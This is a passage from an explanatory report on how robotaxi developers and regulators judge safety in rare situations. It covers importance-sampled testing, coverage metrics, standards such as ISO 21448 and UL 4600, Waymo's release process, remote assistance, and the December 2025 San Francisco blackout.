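| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

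On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in adversarial traffic as in natural traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,300 tests would have been enough.

Feng and colleagues checked this result against 234 million simulated runs in natural traffic. The weighted rates of different crash types agreed within the experiment's precision. This is strong evidence that the method can reproduce the crash rate of a given traffic model.

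The evidence from the test tracks is weaker. The team drove a Lincoln with open-source driving software on real tracks and added virtual traffic. They didn't do 25 million drives in natural traffic for comparison, so the track figures for natural traffic must be calculations. With only 156 runs, the tests could easily miss a kind of crash that the adversarial traffic is rarely set up to cause, as in the spray example. The experiments also left out weather and varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, two of the six PEGASUS layers.

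### Scenarios from diffusion and language models

Much of the work from 2026 generates vehicle paths with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise, step by step, into something that resembles their training data. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) steer selected vehicles towards dangerous behaviour as the model generates their paths, for example by making one cut in sharply or brake in front of the car being tested.

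The same model also plans the car's own driving, which avoids training a second model but could give the test and the planner the same blind spots. If the model has never learned that a truck can lose its load, it may neither plan for this nor generate it as a test.

Diffusion normally takes many steps, which is slow, but *RiskFlow* (2026) generates dangerous traffic in one step. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) notes that most methods take the starting positions from recorded drives and change only what happens next. Its diffusion model also generates the starting scene, and it uses reinforcement learning to make dangerous interactions more likely.

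Language models let engineers describe a scenario in ordinary words. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), a language model acts out a scenario, then a diffusion model regenerates it. But *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) reports that earlier language-model methods could produce syntax errors and self-contradictory scenes. Its method builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios.

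Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, add more checks on the language model's output. The model drafts a formal specification from a description, and a separate program checks that the draft is well formed. Another program then takes traffic generated by a diffusion model and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the specification. It plans the attacking vehicle's path as if the car under test won't react, then lets the car respond. The software accepts the finished scenario only if it meets the same specification.

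Zeng and colleagues started from written descriptions and obtained at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash types that the public data could represent. The method used the same settings for every type of scenario, and it produced valid scenarios at a rate 14 percentage points higher than a method tuned separately for each type.

These projects focus on generating dangerous scenarios. To estimate a crash rate, developers also need to know how likely each scenario is in real traffic.

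#### Would it happen on a real road?

A vehicle that swerves across three lanes to hit the robotaxi will cause a failure, but fixing that failure may not improve safety. Most of these methods are designed to avoid such scenarios. Adaptive stress testing penalises improbable actions, O'Kelly and colleagues limit how far their simulated drivers can depart from the behaviour they imitate, and Zeng and colleagues change the original traffic as little as possible.

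These limits can also exclude hazards that developers need to test. A model trained on ordinary driving may treat a wrong-way driver as unrealistic because its data contains no examples. Engineers can add such cases by hand from crash records or traffic rules. According to *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), this knowledge-based approach is easier to interpret and matches real safety concerns better.

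### The traffic model is weakest where it matters most

To calculate the weights, engineers need to know how often each dangerous scenario happens in real traffic. They usually take this from a traffic model, which is least reliable for rare events because its training data contains few of them. Suppose all of a car's crashes involve vehicles reversing on a motorway, and the model simulates this a tenth as often as it really happens. The estimated crash rate will then be ten times too low, and running more simulations will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

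The simulated pedestrians in Koren and colleagues' experiment moved randomly according to a normal distribution, in which a value more than five standard deviations from the average occurs about once in 1.7 million draws. Real people probably make extreme movements far more often than that, because they trip, chase dogs and turn back for dropped phones. Koren and colleagues left a more realistic pedestrian model to future work.

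O'Kelly and colleagues accept that a failure probability is meaningful only if engineers can estimate how real traffic behaves, but they argue that the search can still find dangerous scenarios when the traffic model is inaccurate. That is a good reason to use these methods to find faults, but not to trust the probability. If engineers later obtain a better traffic model, they can correct the probability by recalculating the weights for existing runs, as long as those runs include the important failures.

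### A car wash that isn't in the model

A search can vary only the conditions that engineers let it change. Cho and Behl's adversary found the effect of dense fog because fog was one of those conditions. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues' study included only the 16 pre-crash types that the public data could represent, so its result of 11 out of 16 doesn't measure how much of real driving the method covers.

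If the scenario model doesn't include a car-wash conveyor, no search will discover that the car brakes when a conveyor pushes it. Importance sampling can't correct for this, because weighting the results can't account for a scenario that has no chance of being generated. The estimate leaves out any risk from car washes, however many simulations the developer runs.

A language model might suggest adding a car wash, but someone would still have to build the conveyor into the simulator before a search could vary its speed or when it first pushes the car.

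## How do developers and regulators judge that coverage is enough?

Engineers usually judge whether they have tested enough by coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that their tests include. Coverage depends on which situations they put in the set. If they left out car washes, their tests could cover 95 percent of the set, or even all of it, without including one.

### Coverage of what?

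Developers count coverage over at least four kinds of set, and a car wash can be missing from any of them.

| What the developer counts | What 100 percent means | How a car wash can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of the operational design domain (ODD) | Every listed road type, weather condition and so on appears in some test | The list has no entry for business premises |
| Combinations of parameters | The tests include every combination the engineers selected | Nobody made conveyor speed a parameter |
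| Scenario types in recordings | Every type in the driving logs has a test | No car in the fleet ever entered a wash |
| Requirements | Every written requirement has a passing test | Nobody wrote a requirement to release the brakes on a conveyor |

A developer's tests can cover 100 percent of one set and little of another. They could cover rain, darkness and roundabouts as ODD elements without ever including a roundabout on a rainy night. One test with a single pedestrian in daylight could count as covering the requirement to brake for pedestrians.

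Software can sort recordings into types by grouping similar ones. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that coverage then depends on how complete the features chosen for comparison are. If the software compares only speeds and distances, a drive through smoke and a drive through clear air can end up in the same group.

Coverage can also shrink when the driving software changes. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a car moves into a gap between two others. A new version of the software that keeps larger safety distances may stay in its lane, and the test then no longer covers a lane change. For this reason, Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing and that each new system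 needs its own test cases.

### Ten parameters with four values each

If a scenario has ten parameters, such as spray density and approach speed, and engineers choose four values for each, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. At ten seconds a run, one computer would need about four months to try them all.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering combinations of only a few parameters at a time. Its pairwise form requires every value of each parameter to appear at least once with every value of each other parameter. Ten parameters with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so the tests have to cover 720 combinations. Each test covers 45 of these, one for each pair of parameters, so at least 16 tests are necessary. In practice, software that chooses the tests efficiently needs a few dozen.

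The car-wash scenario described earlier has up to 13,500 combinations of values but at most 333 pairs of values. Covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, and probably not many more, which is few enough to stage in a rented wash over a night or two.

Pairwise testing works well if most faults depend on only one or two conditions. It would include a soap film together with a low sun, but it can miss a fault that also needs a third condition, such as a pedestrian in pale clothes. Ten parameters with four values each form 120 groups of three, and each group has 64 combinations of values, for a total of 7,680. Since one test covers 120 of these combinations, 30 tests cover at most 3,600, less than half. Covering all of them takes at least 64 tests and usually many more.

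Testing only selected values also leaves gaps between them. A car that copes with 40 and 60 percent spray may still fail at 50 percent if its software switches from one sensor to another at that level. Because the tests don't reflect how often each condition occurs in real traffic, engineers can't convert the share of failed tests into a probability of failure on the road.

Covering every combination isn't realistic even in simulation. In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner estimated that matching the test distance required for a purely statistical proof would take about ten times as many scenarios as a developer could feasibly simulate. They think other methods could close the gap, but add that everyone involved has to accept the coverage criterion. A regulator concerned with combinations of three conditions won't be satisfied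 by tests that only cover every combination of two.

### The chance of meeting a new kind

Pairwise coverage includes only the parameters that engineers thought of. To estimate how much they haven't seen, they can count the kinds of event that their fleet has recorded exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which owes its name to the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ *n*₁/*N*

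Here *N* is the number of recorded events and *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 100,000 events and 50 kinds appear once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 50/100,000, or 0.05 percent. A fleet that records 1,000 events a day would meet a new kind about once every two days.

This works because if you remove one event from the records, its kind will be missing from the rest only when that kind appeared exactly once. That is true of 50 of the 100,000 events, so an event removed at random would be of a kind not found among the others 0.05 percent of the time.

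The estimate gives the combined chance of all unseen kinds of event, but not how many kinds there are. A chance of 0.05 percent could come from 50 kinds that each make up one in 100,000 events, or from 50,000 kinds that each make up one in 100 million. A developer could work through a list of 50, but Koopman's heavy-tail argument is about situations like the 50,000. The estimate also doesn't distinguish harmless kinds from deadly ones.

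The estimate assumes that events are independent, come from an unchanging mix and are sorted consistently into kinds. Events recorded by a fleet are often not independent. If 40 cars record the same flooded street in one afternoon, the flood counts as a kind seen 40 times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low. Sorting matters just as much, because engineers who put every unfamiliar object under "debris" will have far fewer kinds seen once than engineers who separate mattresses from ladders.

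The mix of events differs between cities. Suppose a developer applies its Phoenix estimate of 0.05 percent to a city where 2 percent of events involve snow. The chance that its first event there is new is at least 2 percent, 40 times the estimate. More driving in Phoenix would not have revealed this. The developer needs a separate count for the new city, and probably another when the season changes.

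#### A rule for when to stop

Hauer and colleagues turn a related calculation into a rule for when to stop collecting data. They treat scenario types like the stickers in a football album, where a collector wants to know how many to buy to get every player:

1. Engineers sort recorded driving into types and measure how often each one occurs.
2. They add a hypothetical undiscovered type and choose its probability.
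3. A computer draws types at random until every type has appeared, including the hypothetical one. It repeats this many times to find how many draws are enough in, say, 99 percent of cases.
4. If the real collection is larger than that and contains no new type, the engineers stop.

With 45 known types, the rule requires about 46,600 recorded scenarios if a hypothetical type makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, and about 513,000 if it makes up one in 100,000. When the hypothetical type is by far the rarest, the number of known types hardly matters, and the number of scenarios required for 95 percent is close to what the simple 3/*n* bound gives. Three of the four sets of frequencies in the experiment were invented, and the fourth, from US driving data, had only six types.

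Hauer and colleagues calculate that if a type of scenario makes up at least one in 10,000 scenarios, a collection of 50,000 would very probably contain it. They overstate this result when they conclude that such a collection would show with 99 percent probability that no undiscovered type is that common. The calculation doesn't give the probability that no such type exists.

A list can also count as complete under the rule when many rarer types are missing. Suppose there are 1,000 other types, each making up one in a million scenarios. A collection of 50,000 scenarios would contain about 49 of these types. The remaining 951 don't count under the rule because each is rarer than one in 10,000, yet together they make up nearly one in 1,000 scenarios. The Good-Turing estimate would reveal this, since almost all of the 49 would have appeared only once.

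The rule has the same problem with new places. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenario types that are common in the mountains.

### Scores for a scenario database

Developers can also measure how well a database of scenarios covers the recordings it came from. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) propose four scores for this and try them on HighD, a collection of drone videos of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They sort the traffic into ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and give the scenarios 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left".

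The first score measures coverage of the ODD. It checks whether every tag appears in every category at least *n* times:

coverage = average of min(*n*, *N*)/*n* over all pairs of a tag and a category

*N* is the number of recorded scenarios with that tag in that category. With *n* set to 10, the score was 100 percent. The rarest pair of tag and category had 12 recordings, so it would count as 12 percent covered with *n* set to 100.

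The other three scores measure how much of the recordings the categories describe. About 75 percent of the moments in the data belonged to at least one scenario. In most of the rest, nothing in the ten categories was happening, for example because no other vehicle was nearby. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would bring the score to 100 percent without any new recordings.

The last two scores count vehicles instead of moments. They were high for vehicles directly ahead but much lower when the researchers included vehicles behind, because only one category had a main vehicle that could stay behind the car throughout. This gap would be serious on real roads, since most of Waymo's serious crashes were rear impacts.

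de Gelder and colleagues point out that broad categories such as "driving on a motorway" can produce a perfect score while telling engineers almost nothing. Software that detects scenarios where there are none also raises the score. They leave it to future work to decide what score is high enough. They also distinguish the ODD from the conditions a car actually meets. A database can cover all of the first and miss part of the second, as when a street floods on a day with no rain in the forecast.

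### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken, starts from the assumption that no list of scenarios is complete. It divides all scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car passes a wash with a tidy queue, and engineers have tested this | Area 2: engineers know that the car brakes for drifting spray |
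| Unknown | Area 4: the car would handle a conveyor safely, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the car would brake on a conveyor, and nobody has thought of it |

The developer tries to shrink both hazardous areas. For a known hazard, engineers can change the software, add a sensor or exclude the situation from the ODD, then test the result. They have to search for unknown hazards, using the hazard analyses, fleet logs and simulations described earlier. Once they find a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and they can work on it.

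Nobody can list what remains in area 3, so the developer has to argue that the residual risk, the risk left after this work, is acceptable. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) divides the argument into global criteria for the car's total risk and scenario-based criteria for particular situations. Both are useful because a car could have a low overall injury rate and still behave badly around school buses. For the scenario-based criteria, the developer has to address both known and unknown scenarios.

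*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how a developer turns a principle into a number it can test. The developer picks a benchmark to match and a reason for accepting some risk, such as being at least as safe as comparable systems or reducing the harm that would otherwise occur. From the benchmark it derives an acceptance criterion, and from that a validation target with a clear pass or fail. For example, if the criterion is at most one injury from needless hard braking per million hours, the target could be 3 million hours without such an injury, by the 3/*n* rule. The target also covers unknown causes of needless braking, as long as the test driving resembles the driving done in service.

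A companion standard, ISO 34502, deals with the known side in more detail. Developers identify factors that could make driving risky, build critical scenarios from them and test whether the system is free of unreasonable risk. The standard groups these factors by whether they disturb perception, the handling of traffic or control of the vehicle. In a car wash, foam would be a perception factor and the push of the conveyor a vehicle-control factor. An engineer who worked carefully through the vehicle-control factors might think of the conveyor, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

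### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, calls for a safety case from the developer instead of a particular number of tests or miles. The main claim in a safety case might be that a robotaxi is acceptably safe in Phoenix. Narrower claims support it, such as "the car does not enter active fire scenes", each with an argument and evidence. An assessor can challenge any step, for instance by asking whether tests with theatrical fog support a claim about smoke.

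The standard also lists many hazards and other matters to consider. The lists help teams think of items they would otherwise have missed, though no list is complete.

After release, the developer monitors safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show a claim in the safety case to be false. If the safety case relies on cars entering a fire scene less than once in 10 million miles, and the fleet does so three times in 5 million, the claim has failed even if nobody was hurt. The developer then has to correct the car or the safety case. Monitoring makes the safety case less dependent on a complete list of edge cases before release, but the fleet still has to detect that it entered a fire scene, and the indicator won't be triggered if the log records only a smooth drive through thin smoke.

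### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of how a robotaxi company decides that its software is ready. It builds on the safety-case approach that Waymo presented in 2023, which considers hazards from the car's design, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. For example, a sensor's blind spot would be a design hazard, passing too close to a cyclist would be a behavioural hazard, and a depot sending out a car with a dirty lens would be an operational hazard.

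Waymo reviews each release against twelve criteria: system safety, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, high-severity risks, conservative estimates of how much harm a software bug could do, risk management, and field safety.

The criterion for high-severity risks is the most relevant to rare situations. Engineers assess how well they have covered reasonably foreseeable scenarios with a high potential for injury, how confident they are that few unknown ones remain, and how the software is likely to perform in them. One indicator of how many remain unknown is how quickly new ones turn up. This measure resembles the Good-Turing estimate and shares its weakness. The rate falls when few undiscovered scenarios remain, but also when engineers search less hard or the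 cars keep driving the same streets.

Waymo's criterion for impeded progress covers improper stops, slow driving and strandings, in which staff have to retrieve the car. Waymo compares these with target rates and looks separately at stops near fast roads and delays to other vehicles. Crash counts leave out these failures, so the criterion is a useful addition. Favarò and colleagues don't say whether delaying an ambulance counts for more than delaying a private car for the same time.

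For verification, every requirement has measurable checks, and Waymo assesses the risk of any requirement that hasn't passed them. It also adds missing requirements that it finds through other criteria, which is sensible because a car could pass every check even if no requirement covered a hazard such as smoke.

#### Who makes the decision

Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The Board also approves the targets in advance, which makes it harder to relax them after the results are known.

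The Board can approve software with restrictions. It can exclude a condition such as denser fog, release the software to part of the fleet first, limit how many miles the fleet may drive, or decide how to divide those miles among cities. A mileage limit doesn't make the car safer in a rare situation, but it gives Waymo time to learn from other events before that situation comes up.

No criterion automatically outranks the others, and Waymo combines the results by judgement instead of adding them into one risk figure. But Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked or restricted a deployment. They publish no targets, and they give even the frequency above which Waymo prioritises a group of high-injury scenarios only as "X%". Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how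 to build the case for readiness.

Other developers have published less detailed accounts or different parts of the argument. Favarò and colleagues point to two self-driving truck companies. Aurora has published a framework that sets out the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik has committed to outside validation. A published structure shows which claims a company intends to support, but without the evidence, readers can't tell whether it has supported them.

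#### Who checks the result

Waymo has a separate team of employees, who didn't develop or run the methods described, write its safety case, and another employee reviews it for bias.

Outside checks have so far focused on procedure. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. TÜV SÜD had earlier evaluated Waymo's programme for first responders. According to the trade site EVMagz, the auditors found that the safety case programme met an industry best practice and ISO 15026-2, a general standard for assurance cases.

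An auditor can check whether Waymo follows its own process and whether that process is reasonable. This has some value, because a company in a hurry may skip steps. But the audit doesn't measure how often the cars drive into fire scenes. About eight months after the announcement, NHTSA sent a letter about emergency scenes, and Axios reported that Waymo was its main target.

### What regulators require

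WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules of June 2026 require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Its maker must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk, have its safety management audited, and use test environments, including simulators, that meet credibility criteria.

The UN forum adopted the same rules in two votes, each under a different treaty, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no such recognition. Sidley explains that each country in that agreement must put the rules into effect through its own rulemaking.

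Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected this about a month after adoption, while AFP's report in The Korea Herald gave January 2027, citing an official of the UN working group. January is more plausible for the version under the 1958 agreement, which normally allows at least six months before a new regulation takes effect. If so, that version isn't yet in force in December 2026.

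The UN rules call for some evidence on rare situations. The draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises covers performance in nominal, critical and failure situations, and tests to confirm what the maker has reported. A proposal from June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have makers document what each simulation toolchain covers and identify its limits. That could reveal, for example, that simulated foam doesn't leave a film of soap on the lens as real foam does. Whether anyone tests a vehicle in smoke or a car wash will still depend on the maker's hazard analysis and on what the assessor asks.

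The European Union already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the rules define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, take human driving as the baseline and tie the acceptance criteria to the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive. The regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. That is two and a half times Waymo's total mileage, so a developer seeking approval has to rely largely on scenarios and argument.

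The review also finds it unclear which harms the regulation covers. A developer could read the regulation as mainly about crashes, in which case evidence about blocked fire engines might not be needed.

China led drafting of the core content of the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In June 2026, China's industry ministry was still preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The ministry said these standards would be more detailed than the global rules and would include user training, which matters mostly at Level 3.

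In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal equipment standards, and NHTSA is still developing its performance standard. A developer therefore doesn't have to show NHTSA before release that its car can handle smoke or a flood. The exemption Zoox received in July 2026 for its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, doesn't change this, because such exemptions concern equipment standards written for cars with a human driver.

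States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. Before its new rules of April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had proposed requiring light vehicles to complete at least 50,000 test miles at each stage and developers to submit a safety case. Testing over that distance can reveal whether a car drives badly in ordinary traffic, but evidence on rare situations would have to come from the safety case. The state can also restrict a service after release, as it did with its freeway order against Waymo.

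## What does the car do in a situation no test covered?

Sooner or later a driverless car will meet something that its developers never tested. They can't program a response to a thing they haven't thought of, so they give the car a general procedure, called a fallback, for when it is unsure or can't continue. The steps usually come in this order:

1. The car detects that the scene is unfamiliar, that a sensor is degraded or that it is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD).
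2. It slows down, which gives it more time to collect sensor data. Halving its speed also cuts its braking distance to a quarter.
3. If it still can't decide, it asks for remote assistance.
4. If no usable answer comes, it enters a minimal risk condition. At best it parks out of traffic, and at worst it stops in its lane.
5. Staff travel to the car and drive it away or have it towed.

### Limits set before the trip

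The simplest protection is to keep the car away from such situations. Developers can mark a road on the map as closed to their cars, or suspend service when the weather passes a set limit. City authorities can also ask companies to keep their cars away temporarily. During a fire, for example, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers send "avoid the area" messages to robotaxi companies.

A limit works badly if the car detects it too late. In March 2026, a Waymo passenger in Miami wrote on Reddit that construction had forced the car to the edge of its permitted area. The passenger said, as Understanding AI reported, that the car braked abruptly and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes, with other cars swerving around it, until a tow truck came. Waymo said the event fell short of its standard.

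At 45 mph, a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 67 metres to stop, so its software has to look for a safe stopping place well before the boundary. Weather limits raise a similar problem, because suspending service stops new trips but cars already on the road still have to get back through the rain.

### How software detects an unfamiliar scene

One approach uses the perception network's own uncertainty. The network gives each possible label a probability *p*, and software can measure how evenly it has spread them with the entropy:

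*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

With two labels, probabilities of 99 and 1 percent give an entropy of 0.06, while an even split gives 0.69. But the probabilities have to add up to one across the labels the network was trained on, so a network trained without car-wash curtains may label a curtain a wall with 97 percent confidence, which gives a low entropy.

Software can also check for disagreement between sensors, or among several networks trained from different starting points. If the camera software classifies the road as open but the lidar detects something hanging across it, the car has a reason to slow down. But networks trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

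A third approach measures how far a scene lies from the training data. A network turns the scene into a list of numbers **x**, and the software calculates its Mahalanobis distance from the average training example **μ**:

*d*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

Here **Σ** describes how much the training examples vary and which of their numbers vary together. A large *d* means that the scene differs from the average by much more than training scenes usually do, not that the scene is dangerous. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume may be far from the training data, while a flooded street may be close to the many wet streets in it.

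Each method needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more unfamiliar scenes but also raises more false alarms. Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes. If that rate is 5 percent, a car that judges one scene per second will raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. Reducing that to one false alarm in ten hours of driving would require a rate of about 0.003 percent, and a threshold high enough to achieve it would probably miss many more unfamiliar scenes. Combining evidence over several seconds helps less than one might hope, because a confusing shadow can stay in view the whole time.

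Robotaxi companies reveal little about how their cars perform in situations no test covered. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report based on questions to seven US developers, found that all seven refused to say how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before anyone answers. This suggests that Waymo has set a cautious threshold for requesting help and accepts many unnecessary requests. Waymo's statement doesn't cover the more dangerous errors, in which a car meets an unfamiliar scene and makes no request.

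### What a remote assistant may do

Most of the developers that wrote to Markey draw a firm line between advising a car and driving it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said its remote staff can only supply information or advice, for instance about an unusual road closure, and that a truck acts on it only if it finds a safe way to do so. Tesla allows more. The letters and the senator's report give these details:

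| Company | What remote staff may do | Delay in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest a path; prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, which they have done only in training | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the car proposes | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
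| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Change the car's path and nudge it forward or back; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |

Markey's office worries about these delays and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 25 mph, a car travels about 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds. That would matter a great deal if someone were steering the car remotely, but much less if they were advising a car that has already stopped and can check the advice against its own sensors. The wait for a person to become free can be far longer than these delays.

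Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in the Philippines, while a US team handles collisions and other complex events. Waymo told Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant spends looking at the scene, though such an average can include a few very long waits.

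The advice can also be wrong. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance, but his office's report cites a case in which a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The finding came from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents.

The car can check some kinds of help from an assistant better than others. If an assistant suggests a path, the car can check it for obstacles, and Waymo has published video of a car delaying a suggested move because a cyclist was approaching. But if the car asks a factual question, such as whether a bus is loading children, it is already unsure of the answer, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong one.

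### Stopping on a freeway

In the October 2025 crash on US 101 described earlier, a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways made a stop that was supposed to reduce risk. It stopped in a live lane, and an SUV merging round it hit a pickup truck.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's filing to the federal regulator, adds that the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign at the freeway entrance before it pulled out. A passenger was aboard and got out after the crash. The car then continued in autonomous mode, apparently along the same freeway, though the road names are redacted.

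The car could apparently still drive. Continuing slowly to the next exit would have broken its limits, and nobody had cleared that car for freeway driving, but it would probably have been safer than stopping in a traffic lane in the rain. Waiting at the stop sign would have blocked the ramp, but traffic there moves much more slowly. Waymo's filing doesn't mention a request for remote assistance. It also lists the car as within its ODD, which is hard to reconcile with Understanding AI's account that this car wasn't qualified for freeways. The form may refer to what the software was designed to handle, not what this particular car was permitted to do.

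The danger of a stop also depends on how long it lasts. Five vehicles came down the ramp in the two minutes and 18 seconds before the crash, or about one every 28 seconds. At that rate, nearly 100 vehicles would have had to merge around a car that stayed for 45 minutes, as the one in Miami did. Which minimal risk condition is safest depends on the car's options at that place and time, so a car that always uses the same one will sometimes create more risk than necessary.

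### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

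In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that a power outage had darkened some traffic signals by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park cars or recall them to their depots.

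The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 cases according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA's account of a March 2026 hearing also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 wouldn't give a failure rate at dark signals.

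A small share of long stops was enough to cause serious trouble. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing made on behalf of the city's emergency services as well, records the following:

- A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
- Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews.
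- A Waymo blocked a street near another fire. A dispatcher was still on hold with the company 21 minutes after the city had first told it to avoid the area.
- Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes.
- Stopped Waymos blocked public transit vehicles in seven incidents, and one of those vehicles lost 41 minutes.

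The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says its records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency, and that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which ended passenger trips but didn't clear the streets of cars that were already stuck.

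In an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark part of the map as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. At the March hearing the company apologised, and said it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. These changes are sensible preparation for another blackout, but an earthquake would also block roads, start fires and perhaps cut the phone network, and marking an area as blacked out would solve little of that. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*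 (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

### Why the help ran out

Engineers call it a correlated failure when one condition affects many units at once. A staff large enough to handle separate problems can then be far too small.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 remote assistants serve 829 cars, and each car needs help 1 percent of the time. On average, about eight cars need help at once. If their problems are independent, the chance that more than 20 need help at a given moment is roughly one in 7,000. Now suppose a blackout makes a third of the cars, 276, request help at once. If each request takes 30 seconds, the assistants handle 40 a minute, so the last car waits almost seven minutes and about 200 cars wait more than two. A car may also request help again at the next dark traffic signal.

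In San Francisco, remote assistants, hotline staff and people to retrieve the cars were all in short supply at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult when remote assistance treats each car separately.

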